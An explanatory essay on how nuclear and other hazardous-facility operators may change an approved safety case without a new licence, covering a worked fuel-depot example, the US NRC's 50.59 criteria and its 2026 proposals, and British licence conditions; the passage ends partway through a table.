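# Changing a safety case after regulatory approval without a fresh licence

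## What does a regulator approve when it approves a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a hazardous facility or system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear power stations, petrochemical plants, railways and aircraft, and researchers and developers have lately begun to consider them for AI systems. A regulator examines the case and decides whether the company may build or run the facility. The facility then keeps changing, often for decades, as pumps wear out, engineers find errors in old calculations, and owners want more output from the same plant. The law must specify which changes the operator may make on its own and which need the regulator's permission beforehand. Any such rule needs a baseline to compare changes against, and the natural baseline is whatever the regulator accepted at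 the start, although that is less definite than one might expect.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to dissatisfaction with rule-based assurance. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance used to mean showing that a product followed specific design rules. Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to doubt whether following rules made developers examine the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers instead treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. Critics reply that a good case is so hard to write and review that a finished one can create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe in it.

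### A safety case for one tank

Suppose a depot has a single tank of petrol, which a pipeline fills fifty times a year (the figures in this example are invented). The main hazard is that somebody lets the tank overflow and the vapour catches fire.

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), asks for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true. For the depot, it might be that overfilling will cause a fire no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the fire will stay inside the wall around the tank. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence. Here, the argument is that the tank can overflow only if the operator misses the reading on the level gauge and a separate high-level switch, which shuts the inlet valve, also fails, and that the wall is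 high enough to hold everything in the tank. The evidence consists of the depot's records of late stops, the test results for the switch and an engineer's calculation of the volume inside the wall.

The case also covers only petrol, pumped at a certain rate, with the offices at a certain distance. If the company builds a canteen next to the wall, the argument no longer fits the site, even though the tank is unchanged.

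The switch is a preventive measure, since it makes an overflow less likely. The wall is a mitigative one: it does nothing to stop an overflow and limits how far the burning liquid can spread. The two act on different quantities. Prevention lowers the frequency of an accident, meaning how often it happens, and mitigation reduces its consequences, meaning how much harm it does. Suppose that the operator stops the pump too late once in 500 fillings, that the switch fails once in every 100 times it has to act, and that one overflow in ten ignites. Then the expected frequency is

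50 × 1/500 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.0001 fires a year,

or one fire in 10,000 years. If the wall holds and the fire kills one person, the average toll is one death in 10,000 years. Without the wall the same fire would reach the offices and kill ten people. The average toll would rise tenfold while the frequency stayed where it was.

Suppose a second depot has no wall but has a second switch, which fails one time in ten when the first has already failed. Fires there happen once in 100,000 years and kill ten people, so the average is again one death in 10,000 years. The depots are equally safe by that measure, but only the second can have a fire that kills ten people. The second depot's figure is also harder to check because it depends on how often the two switches fail together, which could be more often than assumed if a technician sets both wrongly on the same afternoon.

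For this reason, safety objectives usually mention both the likelihood and the severity of harm. *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* (Brookes-Mann, 2017) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's objective for nuclear plants, which is to prevent accidents, mitigate those that occur, and make accidents with serious radiological consequences extremely unlikely. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI system defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or higher that an event kills at least 1,000 people.

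Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends on which event is called the accident. The wall mitigates an overflow but prevents a fire at the offices. British nuclear principles have the same overlap. They arrange a plant's defences in five levels, of which the first is a design that avoids failures and the fifth limits the harm from a large radioactive release. The fourth level, for severe plant conditions, includes both steps to stop the fault from escalating and steps to reduce its consequences.

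### The layers of an approval

Suppose the depot needs a licence and the regulator grants one. The permission has four layers. The top layer is the licence itself, which identifies the company, the site and the permitted activity, and sets conditions. The second is the operating limits, which require the company to fill the tank to no more than 95 per cent, test the switch every three months and stop filling when the switch is out of service. The third is the safety analysis, which contains the reasoning and arithmetic above. The bottom layer consists of many supporting documents, such as the manufacturer's test report, the calculation for the wall and the technician's written procedure for testing the switch.

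Nuclear regulators work with the same layers under other names. In the United States, the operating limits are called "technical specifications". For the newest class of reactor licences, eCFR's *Changes to licensing-basis information requiring prior NRC approval*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations, groups them with the licence conditions and other attachments that are changed by amendment, with the consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analysis is in the safety analysis report, which describes the facility and analyses its possible accidents. In Britain, a nuclear site licence has 36 conditions, and the limits are called "operating rules". ONR treats those rules as outputs of the safety case, along with maintenance requirements, training and emergency plans.

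ONR uses "safety case" for both the whole body of documents and whatever subset the operator submits. Brookes-Mann points out that when ONR approves a case, it in effect endorses the operator's procedures for assessing risk, which it may not have seen.

A regulator's permission can depend on a document that the operator is free to rewrite. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (SECY-97-035), a 1997 staff paper from the American regulator, the NRC, deals with the rule under which reactor operators change their plants. The staff reported that, when approving licensing actions, they had relied on some information in documents that operators could later change without regulatory control. The safety analysis reports also had gaps. Operators had modified plants after licensing and might not have added the modifications to the reports, in which case the rule would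 not cover later changes to those parts.

The layer in which a change begins also doesn't show how much the change matters. Suppose the depot's technician adopts a quicker test, which still confirms that the switch sends its signal but no longer that the valve closes. Sticking valves go unnoticed, the failure rate rises from one in 100 to one in 20, and fires become five times as frequent, although nobody has edited the licence, the limits or the analysis. The NRC staff similarly reasoned that a change to reactor equipment that the safety analysis report does not mention still needs review, because it may affect equipment that the report does describe.

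Even when the regulator has read the analysis closely, it can be unclear which of the numbers it accepted. The 1997 paper defined an acceptance limit as the value or range within which the operator had proposed to run the plant and which the NRC had accepted when it reviewed the application. If neither the licence nor the staff's written evaluation stated such a limit, the value calculated in the safety analysis report would serve as one. Under this rule, if the depot's report calculated that a full spill would stop 20 centimetres below the top of the wall, that 20-centimetre margin would be part of what the regulator had approved, though the engineer may have included the figure only to show the working.

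The regulator also accepts different things at different stages of a facility's life. According to ONR, a safety case in the early stages of design is mostly a statement of intent and principle, whereas a case for an operating plant should have fully developed arguments and evidence. ONR then expects the operator to review the whole case at least every ten years unless there is a robust reason to wait longer.

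A safety case belongs to the company responsible for it, both before and after approval. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says that the company writes and owns the case, and that the regulator wants cases to go back to being practical documents for running a plant. The company also remains legally responsible for having an adequate case. So an approval is the regulator's judgement that a particular case, within its scope and on the evidence then available, is good enough for the company to proceed. It does not make every sentence of the case a legal requirement or guarantee that the case is right.

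### Four routes for a later change

A proposed change at the depot can follow one of four legal routes. Not every regime offers all four, and regimes differ on the threshold for each.

| Route | What the operator must do | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | Assess the change and keep a written record | Fit another make of switch that fails no more often |
| Notification | Tell the regulator, without needing its consent | Give the testing of the switch to an outside contractor |
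| Licence amendment | Apply, and wait for approval | Raise the maximum fill level from 95 to 98 per cent |
| Fresh licence | Apply as for a new facility | Clear the site and build an explosives works |

The American reactor rule lets an operator decide on some changes alone. According to the eCFR, the operator may change the facility described in its safety analysis report without a licence amendment only if the technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. The operator writes an evaluation to show this. At the time of the 1997 paper, the operator could wait up to two years to report such a change to the NRC, so the regulator might learn of a modification long after it was finished.

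Notification differs from this because the regulator learns of the matter separately and can ask questions or intervene, though the operator still does not need approval. Brookes-Mann notes that British nuclear safety cases often require either notification or approval before a company can build the facility.

An amendment changes part of an existing licence and leaves the rest in force. It is a smaller undertaking than a new licence, and the NRC generally schedules less time for it. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes the NRC's new rules for contested licensing hearings. The rules generally place applications for reactor operating licences among the most complex proceedings, usually with an 18-month schedule. Licence amendments generally go on a track for less complex cases, usually lasting 12 months, and some routine amendments qualify for an even faster track.

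A change that needs no fresh licence may still need the regulator's approval, a distinction people often miss. The depot keeps its old licence whether it decides alone, notifies the regulator or obtains an amendment, but only the amendment requires approval. A newspaper could truthfully report that the depot had raised its fill level "without a new licence" after the regulator's engineers had spent a year on the application. Almost every change to a licensed plant happens without a fresh licence, so the lack of one is very little evidence of how closely anybody outside the company looked at the change.

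### Who decides, and whether it is safe

Operators are allowed to decide some changes alone partly because there are so many. ONR lists plant modifications, revised fault analysis and unplanned maintenance among the things that alter a safety case during a facility's life, and a regulator that had to approve each of them would have less time for the few that could cause a disaster. Delay can also reduce safety, since the old part stays in service while the application waits. The NRC staff thought that American practice had worked tolerably well. In their view, letting operators make changes that did not erode the basis of the licensing decision gave them needed flexibility, and the rule had preserved safety margins where operators applied it properly. The staff also admitted that an amendment could be a burdensome way to handle a change with little safety significance.

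The obvious objection is that the operator judges its own case and has a financial interest in the answer. The staff had begun the review that led to their paper after learning that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had been refuelling a reactor in a way that the reactor's safety analysis did not cover.

The change threshold separates the changes an operator may make alone from those that need prior approval. The NRC staff distinguished it from a test of safety: "A change can be safe, but still require review by NRC." They said the operator must first determine that the change is safe, by reference to regulations, codes, licence conditions and the risk involved, and only then ask whether the NRC must approve it.

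Suppose the depot buys a faster pump and a faster valve, and its engineers show convincingly that overflows will become rarer. The change may well be safe, but the regulator accepted an analysis of the old filling rate and nobody outside the company has examined the new one, so there is good reason to send it for approval. It is more dangerous to assume that a change is safe because it falls below the approval threshold than to skip approval for a change like this one. The operator must not make an unsafe change even when no approval is needed, and the regulator may be in no position to notice if it does.

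In practice the two steps overlap, because both consider how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Industry guidance that the staff quoted argued that the steps could not be independent because the threshold questions were so fundamental to safety. The steps differ in what follows from the answer. In 1997 the staff read the rule so strictly that uncertainty alone about whether an accident had become more probable was enough to require approval. They recognised that this reading ignored how much the risk mattered. It makes sense as a way to decide who should resolve the uncertainty, even if it is expensive, but it would have been absurd as a test of safety because it would have condemned harmless changes along with harmful ones.

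A regulator can change a threshold of this kind even when the plants stay the same. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) revised the agency's rule, which had applied where a probability or consequence "may be increased" and now refers to "more than a minimal" increase. In July 2026 the agency proposed to change the threshold again. Under NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, operators could use calculated risk figures to show that an increase was no more than minimal. Those with an acceptable programme for checking their computer models could also change methods of analysis without the NRC review that such changes now need. The proposal is not yet law. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hopes to have a final version before the Commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

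## How does a US reactor operator decide whether a change needs approval?

The threshold that the NRC revised in 1999 is in 10 CFR 50.59, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule covers changes to a reactor and its procedures, as well as tests that the safety analysis report does not describe. The operator's own engineers check whether the rule applies, then whether the change could harm anything the report relies on, and then whether it meets any of the eight criteria that require a licence amendment. The NRC sees their findings only if the operator applies for an amendment, reports the change afterwards or shows the file to an inspector.

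The rule is based on the Atomic Energy Act, which requires an operator to seek an amendment for significant changes. The NRC believes it has substantial discretion to define by rule which changes are significant enough to require one, and it has used that discretion several times.

### Does the rule apply?

Where another regulation has more specific criteria for a change, the operator uses those instead. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for the agency's inspectors, gives the quality assurance plan, emergency response facilities and the methods for analysing a loss of coolant as examples. If a project falls under several rules, the operator has to split it up and apply each rule to the part it covers.

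Maintenance is also outside 50.59, because a separate rule requires operators to assess its risks. To tell maintenance from a change, the NRC suggests asking whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. Taking a pump apart and reassembling it is maintenance, but replacing it with a smaller pump is a change. Temporary alterations that support maintenance, such as a hose, are also exempt unless the operator expects them to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

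An unintended difference between the plant and its safety analysis report can also count as a change. Suppose engineers discover that a valve has never matched its description in the report. Unless the operator makes the valve match, it must put the difference through the same review as a planned modification before it can keep the valve and correct the report.

The operator must also check the technical specifications. A change that needs a new operating limit requires an amendment anyway, so there is no point in applying the eight criteria.

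### Screening

Many of the remaining changes are trivial, and the operator can screen them out without a full evaluation. The NRC defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function (roughly, what equipment has to do), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will be performed. Repainting a pump, correcting a spelling mistake in the report and fitting an equivalent part from another manufacturer are not changes under this definition.

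The operator's engineers check whether the change has an adverse effect on a design function. In its guide for inspectors, the NRC treats a change as adverse if it makes equipment less capable, less reliable or less well qualified for its conditions, or if it takes the plant outside the existing safety analysis. A change with no effect, or only good effects, needs no further evaluation. If the engineers cannot rule out an adverse effect, they must carry out the full evaluation.

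This can be difficult because a change can have indirect effects. Suppose an operator installs an electric heater in a room that contains the motor of an emergency pump. The extra warmth could shorten the motor's life, but the safety analysis report may not mention the heater, so a search for "heater" might find nothing. The NRC warns that a screening done only by word search might miss such effects. It also tells inspectors that equipment can need an evaluation even if the operator does not class it as safety-related, and that a change on paper, such as a lower performance requirement for a pump, can need one even without any physical change to the pump.

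### The eight criteria

A change that the operator cannot screen out needs a written evaluation against the eight criteria. The examples below are simplified, and only those for control-room ventilation and backup generators closely follow the industry's guidance.

| The operator needs approval if the change would | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed | Run cooling water through a pipe at a higher pressure, so that it bursts more often |
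| Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions | Supply two independent backup generators from one fuel pump |
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already analysed | Alter the control-room ventilation so that operators receive a larger dose after a loss of coolant |
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction already analysed | Remove a filter, so that more radioactive gas escapes when a valve sticks open |
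| Create the possibility of an accident of a different type | Bring an explosive gas into a building for which nobody has analysed an explosion |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | Put two valves on one controller, so that a single fault closes both, when the analysis covered the loss of only one |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Add equipment that would push the containment building above its design pressure in an accident |
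| Depart from a method of evaluation in the safety analysis report | Calculate that pressure with a computer program that the NRC has not approved for the purpose |

An operator cannot use an improvement on one criterion to offset a worse result on another. The depot in the previous section could not have justified a less reliable switch by building a higher wall. A reactor operator whose change made an accident ten times rarer, but raised the dose from it more than minimally, would still need approval, even though the average harm had fallen. The NRC also tells inspectors to treat each change separately unless the changes depend on each other to work, so an operator cannot present a harmful modification and an unrelated helpful one as a single improvement.

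An operator may install and test equipment while its application for approval is pending, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. The NRC agreed to this when it revised the rule in 1999, after commenters complained that large modifications can take months or years and that waiting for permission before starting to install them was too restrictive. The operator bears the risk that the NRC will refuse to let it use what it has installed.

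### How large is a minimal increase?

The rule gives no figure for "minimal". The figures come from NEI 96-07, a guide to the rule written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association. Those given here are from the final draft of February 2000 (NEI, 2000). NEI revised that draft after NRC staff raised issues with it, and the NRC endorsed the November 2000 version. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2021) continues the endorsement with some clarifications. The NRC's 2001 guide for inspectors repeats the draft's criterion for doses, but it gives no numbers for frequency and malfunctions and refers inspectors to the NEI guide.

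The draft treats a calculated increase of up to 10 per cent in the frequency of an accident as minimal. For example, an event expected once in 20 years could become one expected about once in 18 years. A larger increase is also acceptable if the resulting frequency stays below one in a million a year, or another threshold set for the plant. So an accident expected once in ten million years could become five times as frequent without approval.

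For equipment, the draft sets the limit at a doubling of the likelihood of malfunction. The depot technician's quicker test, which raised the switch's failure rate from one in 100 to one in 20, would far exceed that. NEI intended the factor of two for changes to single components, and it would be too generous for a whole system. Doubling the failure rate of the emergency power supply, for example, would probably raise the frequency of a total loss of power by more than 10 per cent, which would require approval under the frequency criterion. According to the draft, the factor of two and the 10 per cent figure are both consistent with an NRC report of December 1998 on using estimates of risk in the rule.

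Operators often decide without calculating anything. NEI's draft acknowledges that engineers typically judge the likelihood of a malfunction qualitatively or by industry precedent, and it gives examples for these cases. An operator needs approval for a change that makes equipment less redundant, less diverse or less independent. It may replace an automatic action with a manual one without approval if it writes the action into procedures and training, shows that staff can complete it in time under the conditions they would face, and allows for mistakes and the time needed to recover from them. Engineers could reasonably disagree over whether a particular manual action meets these criteria.

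Digital upgrades show why this judgement matters. A plant may have two separate analogue controllers that are unlikely to fail together. If the operator replaces them with two digital ones running the same software, one software error could disable both. The industry wrote guidance on such upgrades, which the NRC endorsed in 2002. NRC inspectors later found inconsistencies in how some operators had performed and documented their engineering evaluations. The agency issued clarifications in 2018 and endorsed a further industry appendix on digital changes in 2020.

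Even with these allowances, an operator must comply with the applicable regulations and the engineering codes it has committed to. Under the draft, a change that would not comply counts as more than minimal, however small the calculated increase.

### The dose calculation

"Consequences" in 50.59 means radiation dose, either to the public or to staff who must control the plant during an accident. It does not include doses workers receive in routine operation, which other rules cover. The baseline is the dose the operator has calculated, even if the NRC has made a separate estimate.

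An increase is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit:

permitted increase = 0.10 × (limit − current calculated dose)

Suppose an operator calculates that a certain accident would give someone at the site boundary a radiation dose of 10 rem, and the limit is 25 rem. The permitted increase is a tenth of the 15 rem gap, or 1.5 rem. A change that raises the calculated dose to 11.5 rem passes, but one that raises it to 12 rem needs approval, even though 12 rem is less than half the limit.

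The NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to review applications, also contains lower guideline doses for some of the more likely accidents, and the new dose must not exceed these. If the guideline in this example were 11 rem, the operator could increase the dose by 1 rem instead of 1.5. Where the calculated dose is already above the guideline, the draft allows an increase of only 0.1 rem.

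NEI gives worked examples for a fuel-handling accident, where the limit for the thyroid dose is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. At one plant, a change raises the calculated dose from 50 to 70 rem. The operator may proceed without approval because the increase of 20 rem is less than a tenth of the gap between the original dose and the limit (25 rem), and the new dose is below the guideline. At another plant, the dose rises from 25 to 65 rem. This increase of 40 rem exceeds the permitted 27.5 rem, so the operator must apply for approval, even though the final dose is lower than at the first plant.

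The formula measures how far the plant has moved from what the NRC accepted. A regulator might reasonably ask why the second operator used up 40 rem of margin in one step.

The allowance also shrinks as a plant approaches the limit. In another of NEI's cases, a ventilation change raises the control room dose from 4 to 4.5 rem, against a limit of 5. The permitted increase is only 0.1 rem, so the operator has to apply for approval.

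Small changes can still add up. An operator measures each change against the safety analysis report as updated, including changes it has made since it last sent an update to the NRC. In the example with a limit of 25 rem, a first change could take the dose from 10 to 11.5 rem. The remaining gap is 13.5 rem, so a second change could add 1.35 rem. If each change uses its full allowance and no lower guideline applies, the gap after *n* changes is

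15 × 0.9ⁿ rem.

After seven changes the gap would be about 7.2 rem and the dose about 17.8 rem, more than halfway from the original figure to the limit, without the NRC having approved any of the steps. The formula does prevent such steps from ever bringing the dose to the limit. The 10 per cent allowance for accident frequency sets no similar ceiling, since each increase enlarges the figure from which the operator calculates the next one. Eight successive increases of 10 per cent would more than double the frequency. The percentage alone would not prevent this, but in practice the engineering codes would probably stop an operator from repeating the same kind of change so many times.

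### New accidents, barriers and methods

The criterion on accidents of a different type covers only accidents about as frequent and significant as those already analysed, because almost any modification could cause a new accident if enough other things went wrong at once. An accident that would need several independent failures does not count. Neither does the rupture of a new small pipe in a room where the operator has already analysed the rupture of a larger one, since the larger rupture would be worse. In its 2021 guidance, the NRC adds that an accident is of a different type if it needs a different analysis rather than a revision of an existing one.

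The corresponding criterion for malfunctions concerns their results, not their causes. For example, a software error might now make a valve stick closed, where previously only corrosion could. If the report has already analysed the valve sticking closed, the result is the same and this criterion does not require approval. The operator must still ask whether the new cause makes failure more likely.

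The criterion on barriers is stricter. In an operating power reactor, the barriers that contain radioactive material are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. Each has limits, such as a design pressure. Under this criterion, an operator needs approval to exceed or alter a limit, even slightly, but not to move a calculated result closer to it. If the containment's design pressure is 60 pounds per square inch and the calculated peak in an accident is 50, a modification that raises the peak to 58 passes, but one that raises it to 61 does not.

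The criterion on methods protects the calculations that all the other criteria depend on. Suppose the operator leaves the plant unchanged but adopts a new computer program, which puts the peak pressure at 45 instead of 50. The containment is no stronger, but the operator now appears to have 15 pounds of margin instead of 10, and could use the extra five for later modifications. The NRC therefore regards a revised method as conservative when its results move closer to the limit. The operator could adopt a program without approval if it gave a peak of 53 or essentially the same results as the old one, but would need approval for the program that gave 45.

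An operator may also switch to a different method if the NRC has already approved it for the intended use. It must then adopt the whole method, including any conditions the NRC attached, not just the parts that give favourable answers. Figures such as flow rates, temperatures and equipment response times are inputs, not parts of a method, so the operator judges changes to them as changes to the plant.

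### Records and reports

If the operator decides that a change does not need approval, it must write down why. The reasoning should be detailed enough for an independent reviewer to follow without consulting its author. The NRC does not accept a completed checklist on its own, although the evaluation of a minor change can be brief. The operator must keep records of plant changes until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years.

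At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a brief description of each change that went through a full evaluation, with a summary of the evaluation. For a newly licensed plant, the interval is at most six months until the NRC finds that it may begin operating. The reports omit changes that the engineers screened out. The NRC expects operators to keep records of screenings under their quality assurance programmes, but 50.59 itself does not specifically require this. The NRC might question a mistaken evaluation after reading its summary, but it may discover a mistaken screening only if an inspector happens to choose that file, so screening is arguably the step in the process with the weakest outside check.

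### From "may be increased" to "more than minimal"

The rule was introduced in 1962 to let operators make certain changes to equipment and procedures described in the safety analysis report without prior approval. A 1968 revision altered some of the criteria. By the 1990s an operator needed approval for anything that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved such a question if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction already analysed, might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or reduced the margin of safety defined in the basis for a technical specification.

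The phrase "may be increased" caused most of the trouble. Read literally, it covered even the possibility of an increase of any size, and few engineers could be certain that a new pump would not be very slightly less reliable than the old one. In 1989 the industry issued its own guide, NSAC-125, to help operators apply the rule. The NRC staff thought its process was generally sound, but they could not endorse the guide because parts of it, including its treatment of increases in probability and consequences, did not match the wording of the rule. Many operators based their programmes on it anyway. Operators and the regulator therefore interpreted the rule differently, and the events at Millstone made the disagreement hard to ignore.

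The NRC could have enforced the literal reading or rewritten the sentence, and its staff at first favoured the literal reading. By the NRC's later account, in March 1998 the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, directed the staff to clarify the rule and allow minimal increases without approval. The agency published a proposal that October and received 60 sets of comments, 35 of them from electricity companies with reactors. Forty commenters endorsed NEI's submission, which generally supported the proposal's aim. A few argued that no revision was needed and that the NRC should endorse the industry's guide under the old wording. Doing so would have been quicker but would have left the guide in conflict with the rule.

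The new wording tolerated small increases in likelihood and also changed what the operator has to show. Under the 2001 guide for inspectors, approval is necessary only if there is a discernible increase attributable to the change. There must be some reason to conclude that the likelihood has risen, and the operator does not have to prove that it could not rise. An operator whose engineers see no clear trend towards an increase may therefore go ahead without approval. This transfers substantial judgement to the operator, and it works only if the engineers look hard enough for a trend.

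In other respects the NRC made the rule more exact. It dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", which had led people to confuse the need for approval with a finding that a change was unsafe. It specified in the definitions that changes to analyses count as well as changes to hardware. It also replaced the criterion on the margin of safety with the present criteria on barrier limits and methods. The revised rule took effect 90 days after the agency endorsed NEI's guide in November 2000.

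### The proposals of July 2026

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The package the agency proposed in July 2026 contains two changes to 50.59, one about risk estimates and the other about methods of analysis.

Nuclear engineers estimate a plant's risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of individual failures to calculate how often they would lead to an accident. One of its two main results, core damage frequency, is the expected number of accidents a year in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged. The other, large early release frequency, is the expected number a year in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave. The second figure is lower because, in most accidents that damage the core, the containment should hold long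 enough for people to leave.

In 1999 the Commission did not let operators rely on such models when applying the criteria, but it recognised that it might do so later. A proposed new paragraph, 50.59(e), would allow it for the two criteria on the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions, and leave the other six unchanged. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must already have found it acceptable in an earlier application. The operator would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster.

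The numerical limits appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency, or one accident in two million years, and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the large early release frequency. The plant's total core damage frequency would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ a year, and its total large early release frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year.

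An invented example shows what difference this could make. A certain fault occurs once in 10,000 years, and one such fault in 1,000 goes on to damage the core. A modification makes the fault half as frequent again. The increase is 50 per cent, which is far more than the 10 per cent in NEI's draft, so at present the operator would have to apply. The addition to the core damage frequency is

0.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year,

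which is a tenth of the proposed limit. If one core-damage accident in ten led to a large early release, the addition to that frequency would also be a tenth of its limit. The operator could then make the change alone, provided that it had maintained the margins and the layers of protection.

The argument for the new test is that it measures how a change affects overall risk. A 50 per cent increase in a fault that rarely has serious consequences matters less than an 8 per cent increase in one that often does. The NRC argues that the models have matured, that they can reveal weaknesses older analyses miss, and that it already uses them in many other decisions, including those on licence amendments under its Regulatory Guide 1.174. It expects more consistent and predictable results, and more attention to the changes that matter most.

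But the new route would be optional. An operator whose change failed one test could try the other, so the proposal can only reduce the number of applications. The limit on each change is also small compared with the limit on the total. A plant that starts with a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ could make about 160 changes, each just within the limit, before it reached 10⁻⁴. The requirement to maintain margins and defence in depth would presumably stop it long before then, so much depends on how operators interpret that requirement.

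The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly supports the package but raises this concern. It thinks the draft guidance gives plenty of detail on the quality of the models and the permitted frequencies, but little on how an operator should decide whether it has maintained margins and defence in depth, where the guidance mostly calls for documentation and justification. These assessments need a lot of qualitative judgement, which the NRC's staff now check when they review an application. Under the new route, nobody outside the company would check it beforehand. The committee recommends that the staff concentrate on these assessments in early audits of what it calls "licensee self-approvals", and adjust the guidance if necessary. It is less worried about the models, because decades of peer review at existing plants have shown that operators can deal with problems of quality and uncertainty.

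The other proposal concerns the criterion on methods. The NRC chose the present wording in 1999 to give operators only a little flexibility where a new method produced less conservative results, because its licensing decisions had relied on the caution built into the old methods. It now argues that the wording discourages operators from adopting better tools. Computers are far more powerful than when many operators wrote their safety analysis reports, and a modern program may predict an accident more accurately. If the program shows a larger margin than the old method did, the operator must apply for an amendment to use it.

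Under a new section, 50.221, an operator could instead ask the NRC to approve a programme for checking its models. The programme would have three parts. Verification shows that the software solves its equations correctly, validation compares its predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the answer could be. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a given method, the operator could revise or replace that method without asking again if the new version met the programme's criteria. The agency does not think one generic programme would suit every model, because the physics and the uncertainties differ too much. It points to a similar shift at the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued guidance on the credibility of models in 2023, and in aviation, where the industry is developing a standard.

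This would change what the regulator has approved. At present it knows which method produced a figure and roughly how cautious that method is. With an approved programme, it would know how the operator chooses and tests its methods, and the NRC says the new licensing basis would focus on this rather than on the caution built into a particular method. If the new models are accurate, operators would be giving up margin that the plant never needed. If a model is wrong in a way that the available measurements cannot reveal, the old margin would no longer be there to cover the error. The proposed safeguard is more rigorous checking where a mistake would matter more. The committee says the arrangement is for models of low or medium risk.

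The NRC and its advisory committee disagree about how useful the change would be for new kinds of reactor. The NRC thinks it could particularly help them, because they begin with few experimental data and could update their models as they gather experience. The committee thinks they may find it difficult to use because they lack the operating experience needed to validate a model, and that the draft guidance seems to be written largely for existing plants. The committee's argument seems stronger for the first years of a new design, when the programme would have little to test its models against, but the NRC's may become more persuasive later. The committee also warns that the package may contain contradictions because it is so broad and the staff wrote it so quickly.

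Some new reactors will hold licences under Part 53, a newer set of regulations meant for any type of reactor. Its counterpart to 50.59 is section 53.1550. Like 50.59, it lets an operator use a different method without asking if the method gives conservative or essentially the same results, or if the NRC has already approved it for the purpose. Section 53.1550 also allows a revised method if an engineering code or standard approved by the NRC permits it. The proposed route for checked models would apply under both sections. The new paragraph on core damage and large releases belongs to 50.59, and those two measures suit the water-cooled reactors they were developed for. The committee reports that the staff will consider other measures for other designs.

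The NRC accepted comments until 31 August, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, a post on the industry forum NukeWorker. Until a final rule takes effect, operators must apply the current eight criteria.

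## How do British nuclear, offshore and rail rules divide the decision?

Under condition 22 of a British nuclear site licence, the operator writes its own procedure for controlling changes. That procedure, rather than a set list like the eight American criteria, largely determines which changes go to the regulator, ONR. ONR can insist on approving the procedure, inspects how the operator uses it, and can intervene in any individual change. Britain's offshore oil and gas platforms and New Zealand's railways also operate under safety cases, but their operators need the regulator's acceptance for any change that goes far enough beyond the accepted case.

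### What counts as a modification?

Condition 22, reproduced in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the operator to have "adequate arrangements" to control any modification or experiment on existing plant that may affect safety. The arrangements must classify modifications by their safety significance, divide them into stages where appropriate, and require documents that justify the change. The condition sets no numerical criteria for these requirements. If ONR asks to approve part of the arrangements, the operator then needs ONR's approval to alter that part.

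A "modification" is broader than a "change" in the American rule. It means any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. Unlike in the United States, repairs are not exempt, and a temporary alteration comes under condition 22 from the day the operator installs it. ONR's inspector guide *LC22*, reissued in April 2026, also lists staff workarounds, changes to safety-related software and the planned defeat of an interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action).

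Because the definition includes safety cases, an operator can make a modification without changing any equipment. The reactors at Heysham 2 in England and Torness in Scotland have cores built of graphite bricks, which crack as they age. EDF, which operates both stations, had a safety case for running the reactors up to a burn-up of 16.5 terawatt-days. Burn-up is a measure of the energy a core has produced. As the reactors approached the limit, EDF wrote a new case that raised it to 18 terawatt-days, enough for about three more years of operation. ONR's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024) records that EDF put this proposal through its condition 22 procedure, although it altered only the analysis and the limit.

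Condition 23 lets ONR choose which operating rules it wants to approve. The operator then needs ONR's approval to amend those rules, however its own procedure classifies the change.

### Classification by the worst outcome

Operators devise their own classes. ONR's guide describes a typical set of four, which inspectors use to judge whether an operator's scheme is proportionate.

| Class | Harm that could follow if the operator got the change badly wrong | ONR's usual role |
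|---|---|---|
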